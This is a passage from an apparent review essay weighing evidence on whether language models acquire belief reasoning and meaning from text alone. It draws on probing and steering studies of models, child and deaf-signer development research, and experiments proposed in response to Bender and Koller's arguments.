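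Nearly all of these results fit the rule that more "think" favours the object's original location and less "think" favours its real one. The exception is the fall in accuracy when Kouwenhoven and colleagues added the direction to explicit false-belief stories. Accuracy there was already close to its maximum, and they suggest that adding more "think" was merely disruptive.

The direction therefore seems to represent an expectation that the character is wrong, whatever the character saw. The passages in each pair have the same knowledge state and differ only in wording, although Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe the direction as a contrast between knowledge states. Besides the verb, the endings also differ ("in the" and "from the"), which might explain some of the effect. The experiment is good evidence that a word cue influences answers about beliefs. Such answers combine this cue, which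 can be wrong, with whatever the model has worked out from the story.

### Decoding beliefs and damaging parameters

Two other studies seem at first to have found something more specific to minds. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The statement might be "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." The researchers trained probes on each attention head of Mistral 7B Instruct to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

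Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most carried none about what Noor believed, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers could predict her belief with more than 80% accuracy. The "self" in the title refers to the viewpoint of someone who knows the whole story. Calling this the model's own belief is an interpretation, because the probe detects only whether a statement fits the facts of the story.

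Zhu and colleagues then steered the best heads towards the state in which the statement is false but the character believes it. The table shows how this affected Mistral and a second assistant model, DeepSeek 7B, on questions about beliefs. The last column is the share of scenarios in which a model got both versions right.

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
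| Mistral 7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering improved Mistral's answers substantially. DeepSeek mostly replaced one kind of error with another, which is what we would expect if steering only made it more likely to treat people's beliefs as wrong. Random changes had very little effect on either model. The heads that Zhu and colleagues found clearly influence answers about beliefs, but only the Mistral results suggest that steering helped a model tell the two kinds of story apart.

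Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probed models of several sizes and controlled for the possibility that probes do better on larger models only because the vectors are larger. Representations of belief improved with model size and with fine-tuning. But even changes to the prompt that didn't alter its meaning could impair them, so a probe's success on one set of prompts may be weak evidence that it would succeed on another.

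In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied models' parameters instead of their activity. They estimated how strongly each parameter affected a model's performance on theory-of-mind stories and excluded those that mattered most for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced the most influential of the remaining parameters with an average value, changing at most about five per 100,000. The base version of Llama 3 8B fell from 61.7% to 49.0% on Kosinski's tasks, while random changes had no such effect.

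Changing these few parameters also made models worse at repeating a passage word for word and, in most cases, at answering exam questions on many subjects, so the results don't show that the parameters contain the model's theory of mind. The parameters mainly affect how attention heads take account of the positions of words. A model needs this information to work out whether David left before or after Marta moved the wine, and also to follow the steps of a recipe. In a Stevens Institute of Technology press release, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, likewise attributed models' social inferences to patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words.

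Some scores also improved, which the averages don't show. On stories about a misleading label, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B rose from 87.5% to 96% on false beliefs, but it fell from 41% to 17% on the controls in which the character had looked inside the container. The damage seems to have made this model more likely to assume that the character was mistaken. For each model, Wu and colleagues also reported the result for whichever number of changed parameters caused the largest decline, which probably makes the effect look bigger than it would in a fresh test.

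### How much comes from pretraining

The models in the lookback, mismatch and "think" experiments had all been through post-training, as had those that Zhu and colleagues steered, so these experiments can't show that text prediction alone produces the mechanisms. Sahin and colleagues say their mismatch heads might emerge in pretraining or become sharper afterwards.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) provides better evidence about pretraining because it used mostly base models. One of its very short prompts says that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, and ends with either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Steele, Wen and Han found that the base versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B handle the colour and the point of view separately.

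Steele and colleagues identify one component of a model's activity, the value slot, that holds a colour and works the same way for beliefs and facts. An intervention that could change the answer about Anna's belief was 87–95% as effective at changing the answer about the real cup, and the reverse was also true. A second component, the router, acts at the end of the question and selects which colour the model reports. When the researchers copied in the router's activity from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, the model always switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never gave the colour from the other sentence. Removing the router's contribution in OLMo 2 7B reduced accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero.

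The study also shows that a probe can detect information in a place where it makes little difference to the model's answer. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, a probe used the activity at a colour word to classify the colour as part of the belief or part of reality, and it did so perfectly. Yet the slot, which controls the colour in the answer, did not separate the two.

Other prompts required the model to infer the belief. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carla sees Anna but not Ben. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carla saw, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B changed their answers about her belief in about 99% of cases. So these base models used information about seeing, although the text stated who saw whom, as it did in Prakash and colleagues' study.

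The router isn't specific to belief either. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same researchers, Steele, Wen and Han, gave three models of about 3 billion parameters sentences such as "In the painting, the cup is green", along with sentences about dreams, films, yesterday and what would be true if things were different. A component they had trained to switch between reality and one of these contexts also worked for others, and belief was no exception. One of the models was Pythia 2.8B, from the older family of base models that stayed at chance on the false-belief stories.

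That contrast suggests that models learn to store a belief separately from a fact earlier in pretraining than they learn to work out what somebody believes. Results from OLMo 2 7B also suggest this. The model kept Anna's belief apart from reality when the prompt stated both, but at the end of the main phase of pretraining it failed nearly all the false-belief stories with an implicit cue. The comparison is loose, because Steele and colleagues gave the base models worked examples first, and the finished OLMo 2 base models had also trained on some instruction data.

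### Does general machinery count as mentalizing?

In people, the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region above and behind the right ear, seems to be more specialised than the models' mismatch heads. Sahin and colleagues summarise two decades of brain imaging in which this region responded considerably more to stories about false beliefs than to closely matched stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Its activity also reflects what someone believes, but not whether the belief is true. By contrast, the mismatch heads respond to whether a representation is out of date, and they do so for photographs and Python lists as well as beliefs.

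The comparison is suggestive, but the methods differ greatly. Brain imaging measures the average activity of very large numbers of neurons, while patching measures the effect of one head on one answer. Imaging also doesn't show what would happen if the activity changed, so a region that responds more to beliefs may still contribute to reasoning about photographs. Researchers also dispute the human result, and Sahin and colleagues cite one study on whether the comparison between beliefs and photographs tests theory of mind or working memory.

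Whether the models' results count as evidence against mentalizing depends partly on whether mentalizing requires a dedicated system. If it does, they count against it, because heads that predict Alice will go to Elm Avenue are not about her mind if they also find the right item in a Python list. But most of Quesque and colleagues' panel accepted a definition that doesn't require dedicated parts, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. A person who used ordinary memory and logic to work out where Alice would look would still have attributed a belief to her. Under that definition, using general machinery doesn't rule out mentalizing, provided that the model applies it to the right person for the right reasons.

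The evidence is thinnest for this condition. A belief goes out of date because of what somebody saw, heard or remembered, unlike a photograph, which goes out of date because of when somebody took it. If anything in these models is specific to minds, it is probably the step from "David is out getting snacks" to "David's information is out of date". Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the final token, by which point the model could already have taken that step. Prakash and colleagues traced the effect of visibility, but they stated it explicitly in their stories. Steele and colleagues showed that answers depend on who saw what, but they did not locate the computation.

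Sahin and colleagues also did not test whether the mismatch signal belongs to a particular character. Their stories only require a model to choose between an old location and a new one, and they leave a test with separate records for two characters to future work. A signal that indicated only that somebody's information is out of date, and not whose, would let a model correctly predict that David will go to the garage. It would also produce the error that OLMo 2 13B made about Marta's belief. No one has looked for such a signal in that model.

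## What language and interaction contribute in children

Bender and Koller also argue that children can't learn a language just by hearing it. Children need to interact with people, and above all need joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Base models have neither interaction nor joint attention, so the way children learn is not evidence that a program could learn a language just by reading. Other research suggests that language itself helps children reason about minds, which makes text look like a more promising source of that ability.

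### Mandarin from a person and from a screen

Young babies can hear differences between the speech sounds of any language. Between 6 and 12 months, they get much worse at hearing differences that their own language doesn't use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, tried to reverse this decline in nine-month-olds from English-speaking American homes. Over four weeks, the babies came to 12 sessions of 25 minutes, in which native Mandarin speakers read to and played with them. A control group had the same sessions in English.

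The researchers then played one Mandarin syllable repeatedly and taught the babies to turn their heads when it changed to another that English speakers struggle to distinguish from the first. The 10 babies in the Mandarin group were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the 11 in the control group and 50% for guessing. The gap between the groups was large, about 1.2 standard deviations. The Mandarin group did as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives.

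Another 28 babies got recordings of the same speakers, 15 on video and 13 as audio only. They heard about 50,000 syllables each, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions, and did no better than the control group.

*Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?* (Kuhl, 2007), which Bender and Koller cite, argues that natural speech learning requires social interaction. But the test measured whether babies could tell two consonants apart, which is a matter of form. Language models learn form very well without a partner, so the babies' limitation evidently doesn't apply to every kind of learner.

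The babies may have learned more from a live speaker because they paid more attention. On a five-point scale, observers rated their attention at 3.5 with a live speaker, 2.8 with video and 1.5 with sound alone. Kuhl considers this explanation and another, that a live speaker's gaze and pointing show which things the words are about. If attention explains the difference, the result has little bearing on language models, since training uses every token whether or not it is interesting. But attention can't fully explain the difference, because the babies with video paid more attention than those with sound alone and learned no more.

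Babies do learn some patterns from recordings. In an experiment that Kuhl describes, two minutes of listening changed which sounds babies of six and eight months could tell apart, but the recordings contained only a few artificial sounds. A partner may matter most when a baby has to find the relevant sounds in ordinary speech.

### Whose toy is the "peri"?

Baldwin's experiments are closer to Bender and Koller's argument because they concern what words refer to. In one (Baldwin et al., 1996), toddlers heard a new word while examining a new toy. Sometimes the speaker sat in view and looked at the toy, and sometimes the speaker was out of sight. The word and the toy occurred together equally often in both conditions, so a learner that only counted co-occurrences would have linked them in both. Children of 18–20 months linked them only when they could see the speaker attending to the toy.

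In *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference* (Baldwin, 1993), the speaker sometimes named a different toy from the one the child was looking at. Later the experimenter asked half of the 48 children questions such as "Where's the peri?" Only those aged 18–19 months reliably picked the toy the speaker had meant. The youngest, aged 14–15 months, failed to learn the word even when the speaker named the toy they were looking at. Another of Baldwin's studies, of 64 children aged 16–19 months, found that they did not attach the word to their own toy when the speaker was looking elsewhere.

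Toddlers work out what a word refers to partly by working out what the speaker is attending to, which is a simple form of reasoning about minds. This is good evidence for Bender and Koller's account of how children learn many of their words. It doesn't show that this is the only way to learn them, and children soon use another way too.

Northwestern University's *By 15 months infants begin to learn new words for objects* (2025) describes an experiment with 134 infants, half 12 months old and half 15 months. They heard familiar words such as "apple" and "banana" while looking at pictures of the fruit, then a new word while the picture of a new object was hidden. By 15 months, infants had begun to learn the new word's meaning from the words that came before it. A language model has to learn every word from its neighbours in this way, whereas the infants already knew what apples and bananas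 were.

### Deaf adults in Nicaragua

Hearing children acquire language, social experience and schooling at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of these helps them understand false beliefs. Studying deaf children can partly separate these influences. More than 90% of deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language when the child is born, and many of these children go for years without a language they can fully perceive. They pass false-belief tests late. *Differential Effects of the Home Language and Literacy Environment on Child Language* notes that deaf children of deaf parents show no such delay, so deafness itself isn't the cause.

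Deaf children at a school in Managua, Nicaragua, created a new sign language from the late 1970s. Children who arrived later learned it from them and developed it further. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested adolescent and adult signers over two years. The false-belief task, as Scientific American describes it, is a picture story in which two boys put a toy under a bed, one boy leaves, and the toy is moved before he returns. The signer chooses whether the last picture shows him looking under the bed or in the toy's new place.

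Signers who had learned the richer version of the language, with signs for "know" and "think", were more likely to choose the bed. The older signers, who had created the language as children, used fewer verbs for mental states and did worse, despite having had more years to observe people. Over the two years, those whose language developed also got better at the task. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between groups because the same people changed, but they were also spending time with other signers during that period.

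Some deaf Nicaraguans never join the signing community and communicate with their hearing families through homesign, gestures they have largely invented themselves. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four homesigners, aged 26 to 35, who had jobs, friends and ordinary social lives. Gagne and Coppola also tested six of the signers who had created the community's sign language, and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

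The two tests needed hardly any language. In one, a participant saw plates with one, two and four cookies, chose the plate with four, and discovered that those four were fake. Another person who had not seen the cookies then came in, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate that person would choose. In the other, a matchbox turned out to contain a key, and the participant had to predict whether a newcomer would pair the matchbox with something to light or with a lock.

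| Group | Passed the cookie test | Passed the matchbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Creators of the sign language | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers with little schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Everyone who failed predicted that the newcomer would act on the facts, as three-year-olds do. The homesigners could easily say what somebody across the table could see, or what a photograph would show after the scene had changed. Their difficulty seems to have been specifically with beliefs. In contrast, Sahin and colleagues found that language models use many of the same attention heads for outdated beliefs and outdated photographs. The comparison is loose, because the belief tests were also longer and more complicated than the other tests.

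Gagne and Coppola conclude that watching people for a lifetime can't make up for the lack of a shared language. But they tested only four homesigners, and all four would fail one time in 16 even if each had the same 50% chance of passing the cookie test as the other two groups. Half of the hearing adults also failed, though they had spoken Spanish from birth and presumably deal with other people's mistakes every day, so the task may partly measure how used people are to artificial games. The homesigners had plenty of interaction, so if they do lack something that the other groups have, interaction without a shared language is not enough to supply it.

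### Children who learn to sign late

*Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure* (Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 33 children aged 4 to 12, all fluent in American Sign Language. Twenty-one had signed from birth, and 12 were first exposed to the language between the ages of three months and seven years. Because all were fluent, the researchers could test whether delayed exposure had effects that lasted after the children learned the language.

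| Questions asked in sign language | Signed from birth | Started later |
|---|---|---|
| All questions about minds | 83% | 75% |
| False beliefs | 82% | 80% |
| Moral judgements | 91% | 70% |

The later children had started learning sign language, the lower they scored overall on the first test, even after the researchers accounted for age and signing skill. But the delay made no reliable difference to their performance on false-belief questions, or to their overall scores on a second test that used very little language. The late starters seem to have caught up on the standard false-belief task but remained behind on harder judgements. Brain scans also showed that their right temporoparietal junction responded less selectively to stories about mental states, much as it does in younger children who have had language for a similar number of years.

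The link between language and understanding false beliefs is clearer in children whose language is delayed. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) cites studies in which deaf children's vocabulary, and their grasp of sentences like "she thought that the cake was gone", predicted their success even on tests with few words. Misunderstanding the question therefore can't be the only reason some children failed. However, a 2025 review, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, describes a study of young adults in which the age at which they learned to sign did not predict their scores. That test was probably in writing, which may have biased the results.

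### Teaching children to say "she thought that"

The most direct way to test whether language causes the improvement is to teach some children more of it. In 2003, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg randomly assigned 60 preschoolers who had failed false-belief tests to three kinds of training. One group practised complement sentences, in which a verb such as "said" or "thought" introduces a whole clause, and improved on both the sentences and false beliefs. A second group practised false-belief stories and improved only on false beliefs. The third practised relative clauses ("the girl who…") and did not improve on false beliefs.

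Complement sentences might help children reason about beliefs because they let a speaker put a false statement inside a true one. "David thinks the wine is in the garage" can be true when the wine is in the fridge, so a child who masters the construction has a way to distinguish where David thinks the wine is from where it is.

Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello published a similar experiment with three-year-olds in the same year, using objects that look like something else. Children improved if an adult talked with them about what each object first seemed to be and then turned out to be, even if the adult didn't use words like "think". They also improved if they practised complement sentences without the objects, and they improved most with both kinds of training. Seeing the objects without talk about them did not help.

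These experiments are small, but a much larger body of data is consistent with their results. In 2007, Karen Milligan and colleagues combined 104 studies of nearly 9,000 children under seven. They found a moderate to large correlation between language ability and false-belief scores, which remained when they controlled for age. Early language ability predicted later false-belief scores better than early false-belief scores predicted later language ability. These correlations can't rule out a common cause, such as parents who talk a lot and explain people's feelings.

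### What infants may know before they can talk

Several experiments seem to show that babies understand false beliefs before they can speak. If they do, that understanding can't start with language. Researchers show infants a scene in which someone doesn't see an object being moved, then measure where the infants look in anticipation, or how long they stare when the person searches the old or new location. *False belief understanding in deaf children* (2024) reports that, on these measures, infants and toddlers between 6 and 24 months appear to attribute false beliefs to others.

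Psychologists disagree about these results. Several laboratories have failed to reproduce some of them, and an infant might stare longer because a scene looks unfamiliar. Those who accept the results argue that three-year-olds fail Maxi's story because it demands too much language and self-control, and that language only helps children show what they already understand. Richardson and colleagues point out that children with late access to sign language are also behind on a looking test that involves no language. If language mattered only for following the story, these children should do well on that test.

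If infants do start with some grasp of belief, children and base models reach the right answer from very different starting points. A model's parameters are random at first, and whatever it learns about David's absence has to come from text.

### Language without conversation

Nearly everything that gives a child more language also gives the child more conversation. A deaf child who learns to sign can ask people why they are upset, follow their explanations, and find out about misunderstandings. In both training experiments, an adult sat and talked with the child. The improvement could come from the sentences, the conversation, or both, and studies of children can't easily separate these. A child who had language but had never conversed would be the ideal test, but the nearest attempts to teach language this way have failed. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning*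 describes a case in which deaf parents tried to teach their hearing children spoken English through television, without success.

A base model separates the effects of language from those of conversation, because it learns from language without conversing with anyone. OLMo 2 13B and 32B still became somewhat sensitive to what a character had seen, so a conversational partner can't be necessary for that, at least in a learner of this kind. Their success also makes it more plausible that the language children hear contributes something of its own. Richardson and colleagues point out that even "Where are my keys?" reveals something about what the speaker wants and doesn't know, in print as well as in speech.

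But we can't infer from the model's success how the sentences affected the children in Hale and Tager-Flusberg's experiment. Two learners can learn the same pattern from language in different ways, and one of them may need to interact with another person to learn it.

### How much language each learner gets

Children probably don't learn about belief as these models do, because they encounter far less language. The adults in Kuhl's live sessions spoke about 6,600 syllables an hour. A child who heard speech at that rate for 12 hours a day would have heard about 116 million syllables by the age of four, when many children start to pass false-belief tests. Real children hear far less than that. OLMo 2 13B was trained on 5 trillion tokens, about 43,000 times as many, and a token is often a whole word. Even Pythia 12B, which stayed at chance, processed about 2,600 times as many tokens as the child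 would have heard syllables. Rivière and colleagues make the comparison with a person's lifetime and still find a difference of orders of magnitude.

These ratios compare only the language. A child also sees who is in the room when somebody mentions the wine, can ask where it went, and has a brain that evolved among other people. Trott and colleagues suggest building such ingredients into models one at a time to see which bring the models' answers closer to people's. A better training method might also extract more from the same text, so a learner restricted to text could need far fewer than the trillions of tokens used to train OLMo 2.

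## Experiments that could decide the dispute

Bender and Koller named several tasks that could test their argument. If they are right, a system trained only on form should be unable to run a Java program, answer questions about a photograph or advise someone facing a bear. Accurate translation without translated examples would also seem to contradict their argument. Researchers have since run versions of some of these tests, but they usually changed a condition that matters.

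### Running programs after reading code

The Java test allows a model to read code, but not to see what any program does with an input.

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used a simpler language called Karel, in which five commands steer a robot around a grid and make it pick up or put down markers. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 texts. Each text contained five pairs of grids, showing the robot's world before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The model's only training task was to predict the next token. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. Most of this ability developed in the last quarter of training, after the model had largely learned what programs look like.

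The texts never showed the grid partway through a program. Jin and Rinard trained probes to read these missing states from the model's activity as it wrote each command. The probes had to predict which way the robot faced, where it was relative to its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1% on average.

The model might have stored only a list of commands, with the probe computing their effects. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant and trained new probes on the same activity. If the activity held only a list, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. Accuracy fell slightly, to 76.7%, when left and right turns were swapped, and much further, to 66.7%, when every command had a new effect.

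The larger drop is weaker evidence than it looks because four of the five commands turn the robot under the new meanings, compared with two in the original language. The robot's direction would therefore be harder to follow regardless of what the model had stored. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison, and the difference there is small.

Every program in the Karel experiment came with inputs and outputs, so it wasn't the Java test. But the model learned to use those examples without a developer first equipping it to interpret them, so Bender and Koller should give up their condition that a learner needs this help to interpret unit tests. They could still say that the grids supplied partial grounding.

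The most informative comparison for a widely used programming language is in *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025). The team trained 8-billion-parameter models on the same 6 trillion tokens, then varied the last trillion. One version included execution traces, which record the values of a program's variables after each line runs. The team then tested whether the models could give the output of short Python functions. The model trained without traces was right 44.6% of the time, and the one trained with them was right 73.9% of the time.

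A model that had learned nothing about what Python does would rarely produce the exact output, so 44.6% is a substantial success for training without the traces. But that training still included ordinary text and code, which contain unit tests, tutorials and worked examples. The 29-point gain from adding traces is what one would expect if ordinary code leaves out much of what a learner needs. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a collection of 1.3 million programs with traces, built because next-token prediction gives only a "sparse signal for program semantics". That is still some signal, and Bender and Koller's argument holds only if there is too little of it at any scale.

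Current assistants do better still. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, without tools, correctly predicted the output of 93.0% of programs on short runs and 77.0% on longer ones. It gave the correct values partway through a run about 65% of the time. With its reasoning setting at the minimum, its accuracy was 46.2% on short runs and about 8% on values inside a loop. These results provide little evidence about what a model can learn from form alone, because such assistants are trained to do much more than predict text.

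Language models have trouble setting aside what they have learned about a programming language, and the resulting failures can look like evidence that they never learned what its symbols do. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a formal definition of a small language, then changed its rules, for example by making "+" mean subtraction. Accuracy reached 90% under the usual rules but fell by as much as 40 to 60 points with changed rules and more complex programs. A model that had learned what "+" normally does would also be drawn towards adding. Marinov (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, found a similar weakness when open-source coding models had to judge whether programs were valid.

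The proper Java test would require a training collection with no unit tests, comments or recorded outputs. Even this might not remove all information about results. One programmer writes `SECONDS_PER_DAY = 60 * 60 * 24` and another writes `SECONDS_PER_DAY = 86400`. Both lines are only code, but together they provide some evidence about multiplication. If a model trained on such a collection could run new programs, Bender and Koller would have to drop their claim that the form of code contains no information on how to execute it.

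### Matching words to pictures without captions

The photograph test has come closer to a fair trial. Text and image models both represent "cat" as closer to "dog" than to "airplane". Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, used these similarities to pair words with pictures. If Xᵢⱼ is the similarity between image classes i and j, and Y holds the similarities between the corresponding descriptions, one version of the task is to find the pairing π that minimises

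Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))²

The method uses no labelled pictures. With ten classes there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, the method matched up to 100% of the classes in one set of ten. A classifier built on the same idea correctly labelled 51.1% of the pictures in a standard ten-class collection, where guessing would give 10%.

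In the matching experiments, the researchers gave the method some help. They used pictures already sorted by class, averaged the many pictures in each class, and looked for sets of classes likely to match well.

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, worked with individual pictures and sentences. They split a collection of captioned photographs in two and kept only the pictures from one half and only the captions from the other, so no picture's own caption was included. They then searched for a rotation that would align the image representations with the text representations. With one image model and one text model at a time, the search failed in 68 of 105 attempts. When they pooled seven image representations and three text representations before searching, it succeeded in all 105. On average, about 1% of captions then ranked above the right one for a picture,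 compared with 50% for guessing. In one difficult case, the pooled method did slightly better with no labelled pairs than the single-model method did with 1,000.

Even at one percent, about 400 captions in a collection of 40,000 would come ahead of the right one. Average accuracy at classifying pictures in ten other collections was 19.6%, up from 10.9% for single models. The text also consisted entirely of captions that people had written while looking at photographs of the same kind, whereas Bender and Koller imagined ordinary English text, most of which doesn't describe a picture.

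The match also seems to be looser in the details. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that text and image models largely agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions within a category. It also reports that stronger recent language models no longer align better with images. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that these models do align better if the captions are clean and informative. Both papers find that a text model and an image model agree less than two models of the same kind do.

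Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, suggest why large amounts of text are necessary. They compared next-token prediction with training on pairs of observations of the same scene. The paired training needed 42 times fewer samples to reach the same alignment with images. A text model with 109 million parameters trained this way aligned better than any language model they tested, including one with 72 billion. The fact that two texts concern the same scene is information about the world, so Bender and Koller could take this result as support. But it also implies that next-token prediction can reach the same alignment with more text, and they had said that the amount of text would make no difference.

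None of these studies tests whether a model can tell how many dogs in a picture are jumping, which requires counting and recognising an action as well as matching broad categories. But Bender and Koller wrote that, without any signal of communicative intent, the form of English sentences includes no information about the things a speaker might be referring to, and that claim is too strong for common categories in caption-like text.

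### Translation without translated examples

In Bender and Koller's translation case, a system succeeds if it translates as accurately as systems trained on translated sentences. Today's assistants translate well, but it is hard to say whether any system has met this standard, because general training data include many unlabelled translations from web pages that give the same text in two languages.

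Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whom Schnaus and colleagues cite, translated single words by comparing distances within each language, much as researchers did in the picture studies. Yin and colleagues note that such searches can fail even when a simple mapping between the languages exists. A list of translated words is also far from an accurate translation of whole texts.

A clean translation experiment would remove every document that contains both languages, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a supervised system of the same size. It should include distant languages, because related ones share names and word roots that reveal which words correspond. Even accurate translation could not settle the main question, because Bender and Koller allowed that it might not require understanding.

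### The bear and the catapult

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear emergency more thoroughly than their best-known example suggests. In an appendix, they gave it a story in which Robinson shouts for help and a survivalist begins to reply, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist recommends punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, GPT-2 had him advise hugging the bear and dying.

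When asked the same question, a current assistant gives the kind of advice a park ranger would give, such as backing away slowly instead of running. It can also suggest improvements to a coconut catapult. These answers contradict the prediction only if the assistant learned from form alone. Most leading assistants have also learned from images, people's ratings and the results of using tools, and their training text may well include discussions of the octopus and the bear.

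A fairer test would use a base model trained only on text, with instruction data removed, and a device invented after training ended. People would build the device using advice from either the model or a person who had also only read the description, without knowing which. Their success would show whether the model's advice was useful in the physical world, without anyone having to judge whether it sounded sensible. If the model's advice worked as well as the person's, Bender and Koller would have to withdraw their prediction that O fails in an emergency, though they could still say that O wouldn't recognise a coconut.

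### Taking things out of the training text

None of these tests shows which part of the training text teaches a model to answer questions about minds. Trott and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing models trained on different collections of text. They took three candidates for that part from research on children: verbs such as "think", the structure of conversation, and certain sentence constructions. No one seems yet to have trained a model on a large collection of text with any of these removed and then tested it on false-belief stories.

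Such an experiment would need at least five versions of one collection:

1. The full text.
2. The text without stories in which a character acts on outdated or mistaken information.
3. The text without verbs for mental states.
4. The text without dialogue.
5. The text with the same amount removed at random.

The random version is needed because any model might do worse with less text. The filters would be difficult to build. Deleting stories about moved chocolate is easy, but many farces, detective novels and reports of fraud also depend on someone's mistaken belief. A list of mental-state verbs would miss phrases such as "had no idea" and "was sure". Removing dialogue would also remove many sentences containing "she said that", one of the constructions under study. The model trained without mental-state verbs would have to be tested with stories about actions, since it can't be expected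 to respond sensibly to words that were missing from its training text.

Cost is probably the main obstacle. The clearest success among base models came from systems the size of OLMo 2 13B, trained on trillions of tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so one run of that size takes roughly

6 × 13 billion × 5 trillion ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations

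A processor that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 270,000 hours, and the experiment requires five runs. A small model would need less computation, but it might fail even with the full text, and then researchers could learn nothing from removing part of it.

Researchers could reduce the cost in two ways. Rivière and colleagues found that models start to succeed late in pretraining, so researchers could take a published snapshot from before that point and continue training it on filtered text. The snapshot would already have been trained on some of the unwanted material, which would make a negative result harder to interpret. Alternatively, they could use an easier test. Pythia 2.8B could already distinguish a stated belief from a stated fact, so training a model of that size on filtered text could at least show whether this ability depends on mental-state verbs.

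The test should also be larger. The usual set has 48 passages for each combination of belief and wording. If the passages were independent, two models would have to differ by about 20 percentage points on one combination for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The true threshold could be higher or lower, because the passages share 12 scenarios and both models would answer the same passages.

### Adding a partner without adding text

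Researchers have run small-scale experiments with feedback, many of them connected with BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train models on limited text. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 135 million parameters on 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers, then tried two kinds of further training.

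One training method taught the model to prefer a suitable reply to a random one. The suitable replies came from real children or from a larger model playing a child. In the other method, the model wrote its own replies and received rewards for them. The reward had four versions, based on how many words the reply shared with the larger model's reply, how close the two were in meaning, another model's rating of the reply, or the probability the larger model assigned to it.

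| Training | Grammar test | Choosing the real reply over a random one |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| Then preferences, with real children's replies | 55.6% | 68.4% |
| Then preferences, with generated replies | 55.5% | 64.9% |
| Then rewards (range of four versions) | 55.1–56.4% | 60.6–63.7% |
| Standard baseline model | 72.2% | 58.1% |

Training on real replies helped most, but it used the same kind of choice as the test, so some improvement was likely. Rewarding the model's own replies, which is closer to conversation, slightly lowered its score. On a separate object-tracking test, the rewards changed the score from 30.7% to between 16.2% and 36.0%, depending on the reward. The results table includes no false-belief stories.

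None of the four rewards depended on whether a listener had understood anything. Padovani and colleagues describe an experiment by Stöpler and colleagues that came closer to testing understanding. One model summarised a passage and was rewarded when a second model, given only the summary, answered a question correctly. The reward changed how the first model wrote summaries but did not improve its scores on language tests. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) proposes a reward based on how parents respond. A model trained on real conversations predicts whether an utterance would trigger a response such as a request for clarification, and the learner is rewarded when it would not. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a student model writes stories, and feedback from a teacher model replaces part of the student's next-word training.

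These designs change the amount or kind of text as well as the feedback, so a gain could come from either. To separate them, one could train pairs of models on the same text. One model in each pair would talk to a partner who has to act on what it says, for example by finding an object, and would learn from whether the partner succeeds. The other would read transcripts of those conversations, including every success and failure, but get no feedback on its own words. A third model could take part in conversations but receive rewards in a random order, to check that any gain depends on the connection between words and results.

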